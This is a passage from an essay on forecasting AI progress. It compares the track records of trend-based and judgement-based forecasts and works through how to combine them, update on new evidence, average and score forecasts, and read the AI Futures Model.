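Multiplying down each column gives the domain experts about 65 times as much credit as the superforecasters. That calculation assumes the four results are independent, but all four came from the rapid improvement of large language models. Anyone who underestimated that improvement was likely to miss all four, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

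The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, compared with forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. These errors make it harder to argue that forecasters underestimate progress in all technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

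Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend. This favours default-growth forecasting, although the comparison covers all 38 questions, not just those on AI. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly.

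The tournament also provides one of the few cases where people who expected growth and people who expected obstacles answered nearly the same question. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the superforecasters' answers with Cotra's inputs to Bio Anchors, including the cost of the most expensive AI training run. Cotra assumed $1 billion by 2025, while the superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million. Forecasters who gave low numbers argued that costs had been stable, that rapid growth was unsustainable, and that companies were cutting spending. In the discussion of *Takeoff speeds update*, someone quotes an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, cost about $400 million. By that estimate, Cotra's figure was 2.5 times too high and the superforecasters' median was more than ten times too low.

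*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes other forecasts with similar results. The machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran forecasting contests in 2021 and 2022. Both times, forecasters underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and experts underestimated it even more. In mid-2022, months before ChatGPT came out, AI researchers thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay.

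A later case is less clear. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted in late 2025 that the best score on a hard programming test would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But a commenter pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time. With several companies testing models, one lucky result isn't very surprising, so the score is much weaker evidence that the experts' forecast was too low than its arrival five years early suggests.

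### Predictions that came too early

Before the current boom, the best-known errors were forecasts that were too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 39 years after that prediction. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In 1985 computers could do very little of that work.

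Self-driving cars are a more recent example. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla started a small service in Austin, Texas, in 2025, with an employee in each car. Google's sister company Waymo had carried passengers without a driver since 2020, but only in limited areas. A car that handles ordinary traffic can still be far from safe enough to drive alone, because it must also handle rare situations. Forecasters make a similar mistake when they treat an AI's 50% success rate as a sign that it will soon be able to work unsupervised.

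In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' predictions were much like non-experts'. If people keep giving dates about 20 years away, their forecasts reflect habit more than evidence.

That explanation could also apply to newer surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that AI researchers' median forecast moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in the 2023 survey. It leaves open whether they were responding to progress or returning to the old habit of placing AGI a couple of decades away. The 2047 date was 24 years away at the time of the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecast of 2050, which assumes AGI arrives this century, was also 24 years away in 2026. The AI Futures forecasts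 of 2027 don't fit the pattern.

The history of failed AGI predictions is also biased, because a forecast that is too late can't fail until AGI arrives. Every AGI deadline that has passed, such as 1985 or 2020, was therefore too early, even if most of the predictions still open turn out to be too late. Forecasts of chess, revenue or benchmark scores don't have this problem, because people can see errors in both directions.

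### Comparing the results

The table includes unresolved forecasts only where part of the result is already known.

| Forecast | Method | Prediction | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | Judgement | Computer chess champion within 10 years | 39 years | Too early |
| Simon, 1965 | Judgement | Machines do all human work by 1985 | Not yet | Too early |
| Musk, 2019 | Judgement | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | Small service in 2025 | Too early |
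| Cotra, 2020 | Trend and biological requirement | Effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year | About 10.7-fold | Too slow |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Judgement | 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Happened | Too pessimistic |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Judgement | $35 million for the largest training run | About $400 million | Too low |
| Cotra, 2024 | Judgement and trends | Benchmark scores for 2025 | Mostly lower | Too high |
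| Cotra, 2024 | Multiple of past revenue | $17 billion | About $30.5 billion | Too low |
| AI 2027, 2025 | Scenario with acceleration | Milestones for 2025 | About 65% of predicted pace | Too fast |
| Cotra, 2026 | Trend, adjusted upwards | 24-hour horizon by December | About 12 hours by February | Probably too low |

Counting the rows wouldn't give a reliable success rate for either method. The table includes Simon and Musk because their mistakes became famous, and Cotra and the AI Futures Project because they made precise forecasts and published their errors. Most vague or forgotten predictions were never scored. The rows also aren't independent, since Cotra appears four times and several rows from 2020 onwards share a cause, the rapid growth of large language models.

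The table also doesn't support a standard correction, because the older rows suggest adding years to a forecast and most of the newer ones suggest removing them. Even among the newer rows, AI 2027 predicted progress that was too fast on many of the same kinds of measures on which the superforecasters' predictions were too slow.

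## Combining the trend and the obstacles in one forecast

The track record doesn't show that either method is reliable on its own, so it makes sense to try both on the same question. One way to do this has six steps:

1. Define the event and set a deadline.
2. Work out when the trend would reach a level that might be enough for the event.
3. Estimate the chance that the trend breaks before then.
4. Decide how much growth would remain after a break.
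5. Estimate the chance that the chosen level really is enough.
6. Make a conjunctive forecast of the same event and trace any gap to particular inputs.

### Defining the event

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether, within four years, some company with at least 1,000 employees will go three months without any person writing or checking its code. This is stricter than asking whether AI could do the work, since a company might have a capable AI and still keep its programmers. Forecasting what AI could do instead of what will happen is one of 14 common mistakes that the Oxford researcher Toby Ord lists in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*.

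A precise definition, though, can make a forecast depend on details that don't matter for its purpose. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord deliberately uses a loose one. He forecasts when there will be AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A commenter objected that people would argue for years about whether this had happened. Ord replied that he wants to know when work on AI risk has to produce results. A forecast of AI replacing 99% of remote jobs could depend on the last few jobs, which people might keep for legal reasons unrelated to the danger.

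That is a fair defence of using a loose definition for planning. But nobody can score a forecast of a loosely defined event, and two methods can be compared only if they forecast the same thing.

### Turning the trend into a probability

The forecaster chooses a time horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, as her threshold. If the best horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every seven months, roughly its average pace since 2019, it reaches the threshold in about four years.

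Under the Lindy rule, a seven-year-old trend has a 7/(7 + 4), or 64%, chance of lasting four more years. She thinks there is a 50% chance that a 2,000-hour horizon would be enough for the event. Her forecast is:

0.64 × 0.5 = 32%

This counts every break as a failure, but some breaks only cause a delay. If growth falls to a fraction f of its old rate in year b, then:

year the trend reaches the threshold = b + (4 − b)/f

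If the growth rate halves at year two, the trend reaches the threshold in year six instead of year four. If it halves at year three and a half, the delay is only six months. The table uses the Lindy rule for the timing of breaks and allows at most one break before the threshold.

| What a break does | Event by year four | Event by year six | Event by year eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stops growth | 32% | 32% | 32% |
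| Always halves the growth rate | 32% | 39% | 50% |
| Halves it half the time, stops it a quarter of the time, doubles it a quarter of the time | 36% | 40% | 45% |

If the trend breaks, it misses the four-year deadline whether growth halves or stops. For year eight, the forecast is 50% if growth halves and 32% if it stops. People who agree that a slowdown is likely can therefore still disagree a lot about later dates.

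### Asking whether the threshold is enough

The 50% chance that 2,000 hours is enough has the least evidence behind it. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo wonders whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough to automate coding, or whether the horizon would need to be 100 years. Wiblin points out that a company needs very high reliability to replace all its staff, which could mean waiting for several more doublings. Three more would add 21 months at the forecaster's rate. Wiblin also notes that as AI takes over the coding, coding becomes a smaller share of what AI companies' staff do.

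The forecaster can make her guess more explicit by spreading it over several thresholds. Suppose she gives equal chances to 250 hours, 2,000 hours, 16,000 hours and no finite horizon being enough. The trend would reach the first three after 28, 49 and 70 months. She still has a 50% chance that 2,000 hours is enough, but in half of those cases 250 hours would have done, and the trend has a 75% chance of lasting that long. Her forecast for year four becomes:

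0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.64 = 35%

The change is small, but the list of thresholds also informs her forecast for later years. If the right threshold is 16,000 hours, the event is almost six years away even without a slowdown.

### Tracing the gap to particular inputs

Now suppose a colleague forecasts the same event by listing what it requires:

| Requirement | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI can do year-long coding projects | 50% |
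| There are enough chips and power to run it | 80% |
| It is reliable enough for nobody to check its work | 40% |
| A large company chooses to depend on it | 50% |

His product is 8%, a quarter of her original 32%. She gives the trend a 64% chance of reaching the threshold, while his matching figures, for ability and for chips and power, multiply to 40%, which is lower by a factor of 1.6. She gives a 50% chance that the threshold is enough, while his figures for reliability and company choice multiply to 20%, which is lower by a factor of 2.5. Together, these two factors account for the whole fourfold gap. The larger disagreement is therefore about whether the threshold is enough, not about whether the exponential trend will last.

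Each of them then finds a mistake. He had estimated chips and power without assuming that AI could already do year-long projects. Developing such AI would itself take a lot of computing power, so he raises that figure to 95%. He also decides that companies with reliable AI would face pressure from competitors to use it, and raises the last figure to 60%. Her 50% covered only whether the AI would be good enough. She had forgotten that a company must also choose to use it, so she lowers the figure to 30%.

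Her forecast is now 0.64 × 0.3, or 19%, and his is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 11%. A little over half of the remaining gap comes from their disagreement about how likely the trend is to last, which they can check every year.

Some gaps won't shrink like this. A list for transformative AGI includes physical work, which a coding trend doesn't cover. The trend forecaster would have to find a separate trend for robots or use an estimate from the list.

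### Updating on a new measurement

Suppose a disappointing model then leaves the forecaster with even odds that growth has already stopped. Soon afterwards, a new measurement comes out that had a 20% chance of occurring if growth is continuing and a 2% chance if it has hit a plateau. The rule for updating is:

new odds = old odds × (chance under continued growth) / (chance under a plateau)

Her odds go from 1:1 to 10:1, so she is now 91% sure that growth is continuing. The measurement was fairly unlikely whether or not growth was continuing, but the update depends only on the ratio of those two probabilities.

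The chance of reaching the threshold is lower than 91%, because a trend that holds today can still break next year. With her original inputs, the bad news would have lowered the forecast to 0.5 × 0.64 × 0.5, or 16%. The new measurement raises it to 0.91 × 0.64 × 0.5, or 29%.

A measurement near the limit of a test should count for less, because a large error makes the same reading plausible under both hypotheses. Suppose a plateau would leave the best horizon at 16 hours, continued growth would have doubled it to 32, and the new reading is exactly 32. If the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ doublings, then:

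odds in favour of continued growth = e^(1/(2σ²)) to 1

METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, covers 3.7 doublings. If that is a 95% interval, σ is about 0.94 doublings, and the reading favours growth by only 1.75 to 1, which would raise a 50% probability of growth to 64%. If the interval covered half as many doublings, the same reading would favour growth by 9.4 to 1 and raise the probability from 50% to 90%.

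Tests near their limit can also hide growth. Once models solve nearly every task, the next result will look flat whether or not AI has improved. If a flat result has a 90% chance under a plateau and an 80% chance under continued growth, seeing one would lower a 50% chance of continued growth only to 47%.

How much someone should update also depends on what they expected. Wiblin counted five developments in the first half of 2026 as reasons to expect AGI sooner, including useful AI agents arriving about a year before he might have guessed. He already expected the time horizon to double every four months, so he didn't count that, but it should have changed the mind of anyone who had predicted a plateau.

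It helps to write down in advance what would change the forecast. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he would take fourfold growth in AI revenue during 2026 as evidence for shorter timelines, and growth of twofold or less as evidence for longer ones. In July 2026, Wiblin reported that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on track for over $200 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year. The two companies and xAI together had about $30 billion at the end of 2025, so fourfold growth would bring them to about $120 billion. Revenue could therefore fall well short of $200 billion and still meet Kokotajlo's threshold for shorter timelines.

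### Averaging forecasts that disagree

A reader who finds the two original forecasts, 32% and 8%, might want to combine them. The simplest way is to average the probabilities, which gives 20%. Another is to average the log odds. This means converting each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), multiplying the odds, taking the square root and converting back:

√(0.47 × 0.087) = 0.20, or a probability of 17%

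The choice matters more when one forecast is extreme. Averaging 32% with 0.4% gives 16% by the first method and 4% by the second.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that the first method is right when one of the models is roughly correct and you don't know which. It also gives an example where averaging log odds breaks the rules of probability. Suppose exactly one of three things must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. Averaging the log odds gives each outcome 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5% instead of 100%. Averaging the probabilities gives each outcome a third.

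Commenters gave examples that favor averaging log odds over averaging probabilities. If nine people say a lottery ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning and a tenth says one in ten, the average probability is about 1%, which makes the ticket look like a bargain. One commenter simulated experts who each see the same stream of evidence up to a different random moment. The experts who saw more tended to give more extreme forecasts, so averaging log odds did better. Commenters reported that it also did better on real questions from Metaculus.

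Both methods fail when the experts have independent evidence. If two experts start at 50% and separately find evidence that lowers their estimates to 25%, a reader who trusts both should go down to 10%.

A trend model and a list of requirements often rest on incompatible assumptions about how progress works, so it is reasonable to average their probabilities, with more weight on the model that seems more likely to be right. Averaging log odds seems better for combining the overall opinions of people who have seen similar evidence. But the revised forecasts of 19% and 11% average to 15% by either method, so finding out why the forecasts differed was more useful than choosing how to average them.

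A reader can also adjust the weights by scoring the models on earlier questions. Two common scoring rules are:

Brier score = (p − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't

log score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Lower Brier and log scores are better. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows that each scoring rule has a matching way to average forecasts, which is averaging probabilities for the Brier score and averaging log odds for the log score. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) proves that the matching average gives the largest guaranteed improvement over the forecasters' average score. For forecasts of 32% and 8%, the 20% average has a Brier score 0.014 lower than the forecasters' average score, whether or not the event happens.

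The two forecasters may wait up to four years for an answer, so they need questions that resolve sooner. On the seven-month trend, the horizon would reach about 52 hours in a year. Suppose her model gives an 80% chance that it will pass 40 hours by then, and his gives 50%. If it does, their log scores are 0.22 and 0.69. A reader who had given the models equal weight should multiply each weight by the probability that model gave the result, then rescale the weights to sum to one. This raises the weight on her model to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or 62%.

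This tests only the trend, not whether the threshold is enough. The forecasters should also ask, for example, whether any large company will let AI release code without human review for a month.

### How the AI Futures Model joins a trend to its causes

The AI Futures Model, published in December 2025, is the most detailed attempt to combine a measured trend with the causes behind it. It starts by extending METR's time horizon trend to a rough estimate of the horizon that would amount to an Automated Coder. It then corrects for three possibilities. Slower growth in computing power, staff and other inputs would bend the curve down. The curve would bend up if AI sped up AI research, or if doublings got easier at long horizons.

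The AI Futures Project runs the model many times, each time drawing a new set of input values from ranges that its forecasters think are plausible, and counts how often each date comes up. This is called a Monte Carlo simulation.

After the Automated Coder, the model tracks "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. It estimates when AI's taste will match the best human researcher's, and then how quickly AI improves without people. The result depends mainly on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. If better taste were the only source of progress, each doubling of AI's research speed-up would take less time than the one before in 38% of the simulations. In the median case, each would take 20% longer.

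The simulations can also account for factors that share a cause. The AI Futures Project, for example, assumed that coding ability and research taste tend to improve quickly or slowly together. The feedback loop is at least as strong as in the project's earlier model in about 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Kokotajlo isn't sure that early arrival and fast takeoff go together. If AI arrives later, companies will have far more computing power by then, which could make the takeoff faster.

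Changes to the model's structure had a bigger effect than new data. With Lifland's median inputs, the earlier model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one predicted December 2031. About two years of that delay came from expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did counting the computing power that experiments need. New estimates of other inputs, mostly related to the time horizon, added the remaining year.

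The model is also very sensitive to the shape of the curve. Kokotajlo found that replacing his upward-bending curve with a plain exponential delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034, although using the recent four-month doubling time brought it back to 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which describes a model with 8 parameters instead of 33, notes that the parameter for how quickly doublings get easier can move the AI Futures Model's date from 2028 to 2049. That parameter is therefore worth varying before most of the others.

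Both forecasters used their judgement to adjust the results. Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of data. Kokotajlo kept his median but gave more probability to both very early and very late dates.

### Ord's case for wide distributions

Lifland's adjusted forecast had a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that everyone's forecast should be roughly this wide. Well-informed people from different fields disagree so much, he says, that a narrow range would require great confidence that you see things more clearly than they do. He adds that the experts' own ranges are wide. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo thought the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work was 2028, but gave only a 27%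 chance of it arriving by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would come after 2050.

Ord considers it reasonable to combine the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil by averaging their probabilities for each date. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away.

This is a good argument against planning for a single year. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book about AI risk, because a book takes about five years to have much effect. He now gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving that soon, which leaves the book with 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He also warns governments not to use uncertainty as an excuse to believe whichever date suits them.

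People who agree on a wide range of timelines can still disagree about how to plan. One commenter accepted a wide range but thought most people should plan for short timelines, because short timelines are more dangerous and fewer people are working on AI risk now than will be later.

Expert disagreement is also an imperfect guide to how wide a forecast's range should be, because some of the disagreement comes from different definitions and outdated forecasts. Anyone who combines expert forecasts has to match the definitions first, then replace old forecasts as new ones come out.

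### Mistakes to look for

Several mistakes are easy to make when joining a trend to a list of obstacles:

- **Counting an obstacle twice.** If power shortages have already been slowing AI companies down, the measured doubling time includes their effect. Multiplying the 64% by another 80% for power would cut it to 51% for no new reason. Only a shortage worse than those in the past justifies a further cut.
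- **Counting a speed-up twice.** If AI's help with research caused part of the recent growth, a forecaster who extends that growth and then adds a bonus for AI's help should include only the extra help expected in future.
- **Assuming the inputs will keep growing.** A measured doubling time can't include a limit that nobody has reached yet, such as the one on chip supply.
- **Choosing the threshold last.** With no clear finish line, a forecaster can pick whichever horizon gives the date she already believed. She should choose it, and her reasons for it, before working out the date.
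- **Averaging opinions that already include each other.** If three people have each moved halfway towards the same well-known forecaster, averaging all four counts his view several times. The commenter who favoured planning for short timelines usually gives probabilities close to what he or she would believe without deferring to others, for this reason.
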